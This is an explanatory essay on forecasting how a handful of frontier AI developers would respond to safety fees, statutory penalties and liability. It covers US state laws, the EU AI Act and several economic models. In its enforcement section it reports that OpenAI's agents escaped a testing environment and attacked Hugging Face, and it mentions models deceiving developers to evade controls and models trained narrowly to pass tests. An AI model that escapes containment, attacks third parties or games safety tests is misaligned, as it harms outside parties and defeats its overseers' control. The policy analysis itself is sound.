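# Forecasting how a small number of AI developers will respond to safety fees

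## The regulator's problem and the terms needed to state it

A safety fee is any payment that an AI developer owes because of how risky its development or deployment is, whether the law calls it a fee, a tax or a charge. Governments have long put similar charges on carbon emissions, tobacco and gambling, but taxes on AI are a more recent idea. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, describes proposals from several US senators and from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these concern jobs, electricity prices and profit sharing rather than the release of dangerous models.

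A safety fee makes AI safer only if it changes what companies do, so a regulator has to predict their responses before setting one. Suppose a regulator announces that from next January, any developer releasing a model that has not passed a fixed set of safety tests will owe $100 million. Five companies train models large enough to fall under the rule. The regulator must predict which of them will test and release on schedule, delay, pay the fee and release anyway, move the release abroad, or drop the model. The fee adds little if all five would have tested without it, and if the company with the riskiest model pays, it can still go ahead with the release the regulator most wanted to prevent.

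### What a corrective tax does

The economic case for such a charge goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when producers do not bear the harm they do to others. He proposed a tax equal to the marginal harm, which is the harm done by one more unit of the activity. Economists call this a Pigouvian or corrective tax.

In an example with invented figures, a developer has a finished model and loses $10 million in sales for each further week of testing. Releasing the model untested would cause other people $100 million of expected harm (the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). The developer finds and fixes more problems in the early weeks of testing than in the later ones.

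| Weeks of testing | Expected harm remaining = tax ($m) | Cost of testing ($m) | Developer's total bill ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | 58 |

Without the tax, the developer pays only for testing, so it releases at once. With the tax, it pays least if it tests for three weeks. The third week of testing costs $10 million and lowers the tax by $15 million, while a fourth would cost the same and lower it by only $8 million. The last column also shows the combined cost to the developer and the public, so the developer's cheapest choice is now the one with the lowest combined cost.

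The response depends on the tax rate. If the tax covers only half the harm, the same developer stops testing after two weeks. The response also depends on how much the company loses from delay. Under the full tax, a market leader that loses $30 million a week would test for one week, and a company that loses $6 million a week would test for four. A company that loses $50 million a week would pay the $100 million and release without testing.

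The charge in the regulator's case is cruder because it is all or nothing. Suppose that passing the tests takes three weeks. The company that loses $30 million a week would lose $90 million to avoid a $100 million charge, and the one that loses $6 million a week would have no reason to test for a fourth week. A flat $100 million charge on every release, tested or not, would give developers no reason to test. It could only stop releases worth less than that to the developer. This is why Faivre and Cen want to tax something the taxpayer can still reduce.

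No regulator can fill in the table's harm column for a real frontier model. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that developers do not bear, but they also call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative. A real fee will therefore be a guessed rate on some proxy, such as a test result or the computing power used in training. This makes the forecast more important. If the tax in the table were exactly right, the regulator could leave the choice of weeks to each company and accept the result, even if a company paid the tax and released its model. With a guessed rate, the regulator has no such assurance and needs to know what effects the rate will have.

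### Fees, penalties, liability and administrative charges

Payments that look alike in a company's accounts can give it different reasons to act. A developer can owe a fee without having done anything wrong. In the regulator's case, a company that releases an untested model and pays the fee has obeyed the law.

A company owes a penalty only after an authority or court has found a breach. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report a safety incident, or departs from its own published safety framework. The Act caps penalties at a few million dollars per violation. The ground closest to the regulator's case is departing from the framework. A company that skips tests its framework promised is in breach,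 which gives it some reason to promise less.

Liability for harm arises later still, once damage has occurred. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes California's SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general seek damages when a developer's lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or very large losses. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. With liability, the regulator does not have to estimate the harm beforehand, but no company can pay damages that exceed its assets.

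An administrative fee only funds the regulator. New York's large developers will share the running costs of the office that oversees them, and none may operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. If the office cost $20 million a year and five companies split that evenly, each would owe $4 million whether it tested its models for three weeks or not at all. The fee may pay for inspectors, who may change how developers behave, but the charge itself gives developers no reason to be safer, so it is not a safety fee in the sense used here.

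### Prices, rivals and equilibrium

Economists usually summarize a response to a price as an elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when a price rises by one percent. If a 10% rise in the price of using a model cuts its use by 20%, the elasticity of demand is −2. Elasticity suits things that many people buy in large amounts, but it suits the release decisions of five companies less well because a company either releases a model or doesn't.

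A price-taker is a firm too small for its own choices to change the price or fee it faces, such as one wheat farmer among thousands. A leading AI developer is not a price-taker, because its releases affect what its rivals can charge and its lobbying may affect the fee.

For firms like these, the most profitable choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two developers each decide whether to run safety tests or skip them. Each earns $60 million if both test and $50 million if both skip. If only one skips, it takes customers from the other and earns $70 million, leaving its rival with $20 million. A firm's best response is its most profitable choice given what the others choose. Here that is skipping, whatever the rival does, because a firm that skips earns $70 million instead of $60 million if its rival tests, and $50 million instead of $20 million if its rival skips. So both skip, though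 both would earn more if both tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every firm is playing a best response to the others and none can gain by changing its choice alone.

Now charge $20 million for skipping. Against a rival that tests, skipping earns $50 million and testing earns $60 million, so the developer tests. Against a rival that skips, skipping earns $30 million and testing earns $20 million, so it skips and pays. There are two equilibria, one in which both companies test and one in which both pay, and the size of the fee does not settle which will come about. That turns on what each company expects of the other. (A fee below $10 million would change nothing in this example, and one above $30 million would leave testing as the only equilibrium.)

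### Who would pay

US state laws define which developers they cover by computing power and revenue. In New York, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later training the developer adds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California uses the same thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models fall outside the New York definition, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A fee with this scope would affect those businesses only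 through the prices they pay.

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in July 2025 that five to ten companies were at the US frontier. A better estimate should come soon, because New York has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Google and xAI also train models at the largest scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan class the Chinese company DeepSeek as a frontier developer too, though a US fee might not apply to it.

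The choice of threshold can change which companies are covered. Under New York law, a young company that spends billions on training and sells almost nothing is a frontier developer but not a large one, and the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a rule that would cover this company because it applies to any company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

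Counting models gives a very different result. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI, assumed what share would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They reported that only two public models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of April 2025, and expected 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. But when they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 a year. A fixed threshold covers more and more models over time, including many that are by then well behind the leaders.

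Developers make the decisions, however many models they own. If one company has ten models above the threshold, the same management pays all ten charges from one budget, and its decisions about the models will be linked. A forecaster who treated each model as a separate actor would assume many independent actors when there are only a few rivals watching each other. A charge per model also gives a company some reason to present a new model as an update of an old one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any legal definition of a "new" model would stay workable for long. They expect the set of leading companies to change far more slowly than the models do, which makes it easier to forecast several years ahead.

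### What a developer can do about a fee

Faivre and Cen distinguish three basic responses to a corrective tax. Faced with a tax on the electricity that AI uses, a developer might design its models to give shorter answers, swap part of its system for a more efficient method, or raise its prices. For a fee on unsafe release the list is longer:

- It can do more safety work, which is the point of the fee. It can also train its model narrowly to pass the tests and leave the underlying risk about where it was.
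- It can change the release date, putting it back to finish testing or bringing it forward to get in before the fee applies.
- It can redirect its capability research, for example towards models that stay under the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the computing line in SB 1047, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's account.
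- It can raise prices. If customers then use the model less, some of the harm may go too.
- It can move training, releases or reported profits to another jurisdiction.
- It can rearrange its corporate structure, say by spreading spending over several companies so that none crosses the threshold.
- It can lobby for a lower rate, a narrower definition or an exemption.
- It can pay and change nothing.

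The appeal of each of these depends on how the rule is drafted. Moving headquarters out of New York would achieve little, because the state's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly there. To escape the law, a developer would have to withdraw the model from the state. Splitting the company would also fail, because the revenue test includes affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts already have ways to disregard such arrangements, and that an attempt would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier.

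Lobbying is harder to prevent. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates, and note that AI companies are rich and organised while the people a tax is meant to help are scattered. The fee that becomes law may therefore differ from the one the regulator forecast.

Paying without changing anything is harder to judge. In the table's example, it was the right outcome for the company that lost $50 million a week, because the tax matched the harm. But payment repairs nothing when the harm cannot be undone. Faivre and Cen's example is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards. They prefer to price such activity directly, before the model reaches users.

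Several of these choices are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move or whether to release a model. As Faivre and Cen note, a small change in a tax can therefore cause a large change in behaviour or none at all.

### What the forecast has to contain

A forecast the regulator can use gives a probability for each action each company could take. For example, it might give Developer A a 70% chance of testing the model and releasing it on schedule, 15% of delaying the release, 10% of paying the fee, 4% of moving the release abroad, and 1% of dropping the model. Responses that can accompany any of these actions, such as a price rise or a lobbying campaign, need separate probabilities.

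An industry average would leave out most of what the regulator needs. A forecast that four out of five companies will test could mean that each company independently has an 80% chance of testing, in which case all five test about a third of the time. It could equally mean that four companies are certain to test and the fifth, perhaps the one with the most capable model, is certain not to, in which case the regulator should be talking to that company.

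When companies respond to one another, separate probabilities for each company can still mislead, so the forecast also has to give the probability of each combination of actions. In the two-developer example with the $20 million fee, suppose the two equilibria are equally likely. Each developer then has a 50% chance of testing. A forecaster who treated the two as independent would see a 50% chance that exactly one of them tests, but that happens in neither equilibrium.

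## How a written penalty becomes an expected cost

In the two-developer example, a company owed $20 million whenever it skipped its tests. A penalty in a statute is less certain, because an authority has to learn of the breach, bring a case and win it. A company deciding whether to comply will discount the penalty accordingly.

The economist Gary Becker set out the calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking a law as a choice under risk. For a company that cares only about its average profit, it comes down to one comparison. Let C be the cost of complying, F the penalty, and p the probability of having to pay it. The company complies if

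C < p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose the developer that loses $10 million in sales for each week of testing has promised three weeks of tests in its published safety framework. Keeping the promise costs $30 million. If the penalty for breaking it is $100 million, the developer will test only if it thinks it has more than a 30% chance of paying. An attorney general with a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 60% chance of suing if she notices it, and an 80% chance of winning if she sues will collect the penalty 24% of the time, so this developer skips the tests.

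A regulator can raise the expected penalty by increasing either p or F. Doubling F has the same effect on this developer as doubling p, but costs the government much less because it doesn't require hiring more inspectors. Becker's model therefore implies that high fines with infrequent inspections are preferable, at least where the law allows high fines. If the maximum legal fine is below C, the developer will break the rule even when it is certain to pay.

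### The maximum penalties

The EU can fine AI developers far more than any US state can. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withheld documents, refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate, or ignored a measure the Commission had requested.

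The US states cap penalties at fixed sums. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and Illinois penalize the same things as New York, including a company's departure from its own framework, and Illinois also penalizes failure to get an independent audit. None of the three states penalizes the release of a dangerous model in itself.

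New York may go further. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill called RAISE Act 2.0, which would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including young companies with almost no sales.

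The table compares these sums with the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $5.7 million an hour. Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or somewhat above that level, but the figures are unaudited, and such figures are often a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Hours of revenue | Status, end of November 2026 |
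|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 3% | 263 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | 0.002% | 0.18 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | 0.18, then 0.53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | 0.18, then 0.53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
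| New York and Illinois, failure to register | $1,000 a day | 0.0007% for a full year | 0.06 for a full year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $1m a day, then $3m a day for later violations | 0.06% or 0.18% for 30 days | 5.3 or 15.8 for 30 days | Proposed |

A $3 million penalty thus costs this company about half an hour's revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the fixed penalties are a hundred times larger relative to revenue: $3 million is 53 hours of revenue, and $90 million, the penalty for a 30-day repeat violation under the new bill, is 66 days. The EU maximum scales with a company's revenue, but with a lag. A developer that sold $15 billion last year and now sells at an annual rate of $50 billion would face a maximum of $450 million, or 0.9% of its current revenue.

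Registration also carries a small charge. Illinois charges large developers an administrative fee like New York's, plus any deficit from earlier years, but the Act does not set the amount. A developer that fails to file can owe the unpaid fee plus $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. New York's daily penalty is the same, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Both states also forbid unregistered large developers to operate a frontier model there, which would cost them far more if a court enforced it. The Paypers reported that a New York spokesperson declined to say how the state would proceed.

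A developer planning several years ahead has to guess at F as well as p, because the penalty amounts have already changed substantially. New York's original Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment cut both by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. An analysis by the California State Assembly records the same cut in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million. Under RAISE Act 2.0, the penalty for a repeat violation would reach the original $30 million after ten days.

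### How much the chance of detection matters

The next table gives the expected penalty at three detection probabilities if every detected breach ends in the maximum penalty. This assumption makes the law look stronger than it is. The last column shows the probability of payment at which the expected penalty equals the $30 million cost of three weeks' testing.

| Maximum penalty | 10% | 50% | 90% | Break-even probability |
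|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (state laws, first violation) | $0.1m | $0.5m | $0.9m | Out of reach |
| $3m (New York and Illinois, later violation) | $0.3m | $1.5m | $2.7m | Out of reach |
| $30m (RAISE Act 2.0, first violation, 30 days) | $3m | $15m | $27m | 100% |
| $90m (RAISE Act 2.0, later violation, 30 days) | $9m | $45m | $81m | 33% |
| $1.5bn (EU maximum) | $150m | $750m | $1,350m | 2% |

Under the current state laws, the developer would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught. Only a large number of violations could change that decision. Under New York's scale, the penalties for eleven violations would total $31 million.

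The same penalties may work for cheaper duties. If a required report costs $200,000 in staff and legal time, a $1 million penalty outweighs that cost once the chance of having to pay it passes 20%. Most of what the state laws require is paperwork of this kind, so a forecaster could reasonably expect developers to file their documents and the penalties to have no effect on release dates.

The maximum EU fine looks sufficient at almost any detection rate, but the Commission does not have to impose it. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company has made under codes of practice. If developers expect fines of a tenth of the maximum, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 20%. For the market leader, which loses $30 million a week and so $90 million over three weeks of tests, it is 60%.

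### The enforcement record

No authority appears to have collected a penalty under any of these provisions by late November 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the Commission had held its fining power for less than four months. California's attorney general had been able to enforce SB 53 since January.

California's biggest case so far rests on older law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the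 state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. This is typical of AI cases, in which attorneys general have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

Narrow definitions in the new laws may be one reason. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's legislators also limited some of their categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

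A forecast based only on the AI statutes would miss penalties under California's older unfair-competition statute, which may also prove more expensive for the company. That statute allows at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a great many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court left in place about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

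The OpenAI case also suggests how breaches come to light. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later, and it has since admitted to more than 80 such losses of control during testing. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with his office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

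Hugging Face had good reason to report what had happened to it. A skipped safety test may have no victim to report it, and outsiders might not notice it for years, whereas anyone can see that a required document is missing from a website. The forecast therefore needs a separate p for each duty.

Some of these probabilities should rise. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must give an independent auditor access to unredacted materials once a year, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements, which include following the framework. The attorney general gets a redacted copy within 30 days. New York announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026 and was still recruiting lawyers for it at the end of the month. The state also encourages AI company employees to report wrongdoing, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind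 AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Insiders may be the most likely source of evidence that a developer broke a promise that is hard to check from outside, such as three weeks of testing.

### Delay, daily fines and losses beyond the fine

A penalty costs a company less in today's money if it is due later. If a company has a probability p of paying a penalty F in t years, the present cost is p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. The European Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024. At a discount rate of 15%, each euro of a fine due in seven years has a present cost of 38 cents. Fines under the AI Act could also take years, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice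 can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Fast growth further shrinks a fixed penalty relative to revenue. If a developer's revenue doubles every year, a $3 million penalty is an eighth as large a share of it after three years. A percentage cap grows with the company if the "preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law.

A daily fine gives a developer a reason to stop violating the rules, which a one-off penalty does not. Suppose New York discovers on the day of release that the developer has skipped its three weeks of tests. The developer can withdraw the model while it runs them and lose $30 million in sales, or it can leave the model on sale and pay the fine for 21 days. At $1 million a day, it would pay $21 million and keep selling. At $3 million a day, it would owe $63 million, so it would withdraw the model. If the state finds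 out only after six months, the fine depends heavily on when the count starts. The developer already owes about $180 million if the count starts at the breach, even at the $1 million daily rate for a first violation, but it owes nothing for those six months if the count starts at an official notice.

A company may also lose customers, investors or staff when a breach becomes public. How much it loses seems to depend on who was hurt. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies accused of breaking environmental law lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain, so damage to their reputations accounted for little or none of the loss. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that the reputational loss from accounting fraud was more than seven times the legal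 penalty. Investors who have been lied to can take their money elsewhere, but people living downstream of a factory are rarely its customers. A developer that misleads business customers about security resembles the companies in the accounting cases, but one that exposes everybody to a small risk of catastrophe is more like the polluters, so a forecaster should not assume that the market will punish it.

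Court orders have no statutory maximum. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change the practices he objects to and give up any profits from them. Giving up profits is a weak deterrent by itself, because a developer that hands back exactly what it gained has lost nothing by trying. An order to stop can deter more, because six months off the market would cost the developer in the running example $260 million in sales. A 10% chance of that loss is an expected cost of $26 million, compared with $0.3 million for a 10% chance of New York's $3 million penalty.

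Losing a whole market would cost more than a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales. Even a 1% chance of exclusion would then be an expected loss of $100 million in sales, which is more than three weeks' testing would cost. But an authority may hesitate to cut off a service that millions of its citizens use, and the developer will lower its estimate of the chance of exclusion accordingly.

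With these additions, the company complies if

C < p × [(F + d × n) ÷ (1 + r)^t + R + M]

where d is the daily fine, n the number of days it runs, R the loss of reputation, and M the sales lost through court orders or exclusion from a market, with R and M both at their present value. Using one p for everything is a simplification, since a news report can damage a company that no court ever penalises. For a large developer under the present state laws, R and M are probably much larger than F. They are also much harder to estimate.

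### When the harm is larger than the company

Raising F works only up to the point where the company runs out of money. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. The company can lose no more than $20 billion, however, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A safeguard that costs $500 million and removes the risk would be a bargain for the public, and the company would still refuse to pay for it. (If its managers also think the chance is well below 1%, they will spend even less.)

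Shavell showed that such companies take too little care and enter risky businesses too readily. They also have little reason to insure against harm they would never have to pay for. A safety fee avoids part of the problem because it is due before any accident happens. This developer could afford a $2 billion fee, though it could never pay $200 billion in damages.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using liability for smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of harms too large for them to cover. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the accident shows that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness.

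In the example, the company couldn't pay for $180 billion of the damage from the worst accident, an expected shortfall of $1.8 billion. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing a warning accident that does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $18 billion after a warning accident would add the missing $1.8 billion to the company's expected costs, and the company could just about pay them.

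A US court would be unlikely to award that much. Damages of $18 billion are 180 times the harm done, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple will be constitutional. At nine times the harm, the company would pay $900 million, or $90 million in expectation, which is a twentieth of the gap. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a much smaller accident. The threat of damages wouldn't help much if developers could prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by fixing only the faults that tend to show up early. The proposal is strongest where the same precautions reduce both risks. The attack on Hugging Face may be such a case, since better containment would presumably also help against an agent that did far more damage.

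### What fines have done elsewhere

There is no record of fines for breaking frontier AI safety rules, so the evidence has to come from other settings. Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) examined water pollution from large US pulp and paper mills, which regularly report their own discharges against the limits in their permits. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the mill that had, presumably because their managers now thought the regulator was more likely to fine them too. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Regulators do not fine mills at random, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical analysis separates the effect of a fine from the effect of whatever prompted it.

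*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies repeat offenders under US air pollution law, where a plant with a bad record can become a "high priority violator" and face closer scrutiny and larger fines. The economists built a structural model, which derives each plant's choices from its costs and aims, so that they could simulate a different policy. They estimated how costly plants find fines, the violator label and investment in cleaner equipment. When they removed the escalation but kept total fines the same, pollution damage in the model rose by 164%. This is a simulation, but the mechanism is plausible because a plant with one violation has a strong reason to invest before it has another. New York and Illinois also escalate penalties, from $1 million to $3 million, but no further.

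Fines can also backfire. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, compared with a monthly fee of about 1,400. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, with no such change at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high.

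Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, until the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would treat latecomers, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

A large AI developer resembles the paper mills more than the parents. It has lawyers who read the statute, it will deal with the same regulator for years, and it watches what happens to its rivals. Because there are only a handful of developers, news of one fine would reach them all at once, so the spillover that Shimshack and Ward found could be strong. But outsiders would find it harder to spot violations by a developer, which writes its own framework, than by a mill, which reports regularly and has numerical limits in its permit. Holding back a leading model may also cost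 far more than complying with a mill's permit.

The day-care result is still a warning about low charges. The Haifa centres never tried a large fine, which might well have brought the parents in on time. According to the New York State Senate's text, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If managers and staff keep those promises partly because they think they should, a small price for breaking them could weaken the habit, and any company that had feared a larger charge would learn how little it had to lose. The risk is greater with a safety fee than with a penalty, because paying a fee is lawful. If a regulator starts with a token fee and plans to raise it later, developers may have stopped their voluntary testing by then.

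## Price-response models and why they need many firms

The examples of the paper mills and the day-care centres show that a charge can change behaviour, but a regulator also has to know by how much at a given rate. For carbon, tobacco and electricity, economists often estimate this with one of three models, all of which work best when many separate decisions average out.

### Three standard models

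The simplest model assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price. If a price rises from P₀ to P₁, the quantity moves from Q₀ to

Q₁ = Q₀ × (P₁ ÷ P₀)^ε

where ε is the elasticity. The forecaster needs the current price and quantity, the new price, and an estimate of ε from earlier price changes. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a unit of model use and a fee raises this to $11. With an elasticity of −2, use falls by 17%. (Multiplying 10% by 2 gives 20%, which is close enough for small changes.) If the price doubles, the formula predicts a fall of 75%, even if the price has never doubled before.

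A new safety fee doesn't fit this formula directly, because it starts at zero and a rise from zero has no percentage. The forecaster has to add the fee to a cost the company already pays. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, do this for a proposed system of tradable permits, which would limit the computing power that companies use to serve customers. In their model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and uses

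x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

units of it. Here a is the running cost of a unit, b is the price of a permit for it, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. This is a constant-elasticity response to the total cost a + b, with an elasticity of −1 ÷ (k + 1). If k is 1, doubling the total cost cuts computing by 29%. Since k is positive, the elasticity always lies between 0 and −1, so doubling the cost can never cut computing by half. That limit comes from the formula Bornstein and Bedi chose, and they had no data on real companies' responses to test it.

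A marginal abatement cost curve starts from the available ways of reducing harm. Engineers list them, estimate what each costs and how much harm it removes, and rank them from cheapest to dearest per unit of harm. A company that owes a tax of t per unit takes every measure that costs less than t. If the curve is smooth, the company reduces harm by the quantity q at which

MC(q) = t

where MC is the marginal cost of reducing harm. The earlier table of testing weeks is a small curve of this kind. The first week costs 25 cents per dollar of expected harm removed, the second 40 cents, the third 67 cents and the fourth $1.25. The fourth week costs more than the tax of $1 per dollar of harm, which is why the developer stopped after three.

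The logit model suits yes-or-no decisions better. The economist Daniel McFadden developed it in the 1970s to forecast choices such as whether commuters drive or take the bus. It gives each option i the probability

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + …]

where V is an option's value to the chooser as far as the forecaster can tell. The probabilities allow for everything the forecaster can't see. If a company can either test at a cost of C or pay a fee F, the formula becomes

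P(test) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(F − C) ÷ s))

where s measures, in dollars, how much the unseen factors matter. The market leader from the earlier examples would lose $90 million by testing for three weeks. If s is $25 million, a $100 million fee gives it a 60% chance of testing, and a $145 million fee a 90% chance. If s is $100 million, the same fees give 52% and 63%. To estimate s, a forecaster needs a record of past choices, preferably thousands of them at different costs and fees.

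The basic logit also relies on a strong assumption about substitutes. In the earlier forecast for Developer A, testing on schedule had a 70% chance and moving the release abroad had 4%. If the regulator blocked the move, the model would shift almost three-quarters of that 4% to testing on schedule, because testing was already the most likely option. But a company ready to go abroad to avoid the tests would more plausibly pay the fee. More elaborate versions of the model can correct this with enough data.

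### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

These models treat each company as a price-taker. Bornstein and Bedi let companies buy and sell permits at a set price, although they describe the market for leading models as an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. If one of five companies needed a third of all permits, its purchases would push up the price. It might also hoard permits to keep them from its rivals.

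A fixed fee avoids this problem, but the cost of complying still depends on what rivals do. The market leader's $90 million loss assumes that its rivals release on schedule and take its customers. If they also stopped to test, the leader might lose only $30 million, but an abatement curve can include just one of these figures.

The models also work best when costs are smooth. Across thousands of factories, the steps in individual cost curves average out, so a slightly higher tax produces slightly more abatement. Suppose instead that there are five developers, and testing would cost them $20 million, $40 million, $90 million, $150 million and $400 million. If each chooses the cheaper of testing and paying the fee, three will test at a fee of $100 million. Raising the fee to $140 million changes nothing, but raising it to $160 million leads the fourth to test.

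Economists can estimate the response to a carbon tax from decades of changes in fuel prices. No developer has yet paid a safety fee, and the small state penalties are weak evidence of what companies would do at $100 million. The first fee would not provide much data either. If the three companies with the lowest costs tested and the other two paid, a logit would fit those five decisions perfectly with s at zero. That fit would imply that unseen factors don't matter, but five decisions are too few to support that conclusion.

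The closest thing to a large price change may be the US restriction on chip exports to China. Bornstein and Bedi argue that it pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find ways to train and run models with much less computing. They believe that far milder incentives could push other companies in the same direction. Their prediction is a guess, because one company's response to a chip shortage isn't enough to estimate an elasticity, and a company that can still buy chips may prefer to pay more for them.

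The fee must also be one that companies cannot influence, and AI developers lobby.

Even a long record of past choices can be misleading, as the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976. People choose with the current policy in mind, so a pattern in their past choices may disappear when the policy changes. Suppose that, when there was no fee for faults, developers delayed a release by three weeks, on average, whenever a voluntary test revealed a serious one. If a regulator starts charging $100 million for each serious fault, developers have a reason to run the tests privately first, or to train the model on them. The regulator therefore can't use the three-week average to conclude that twice as many tests would cause twice as much delay.

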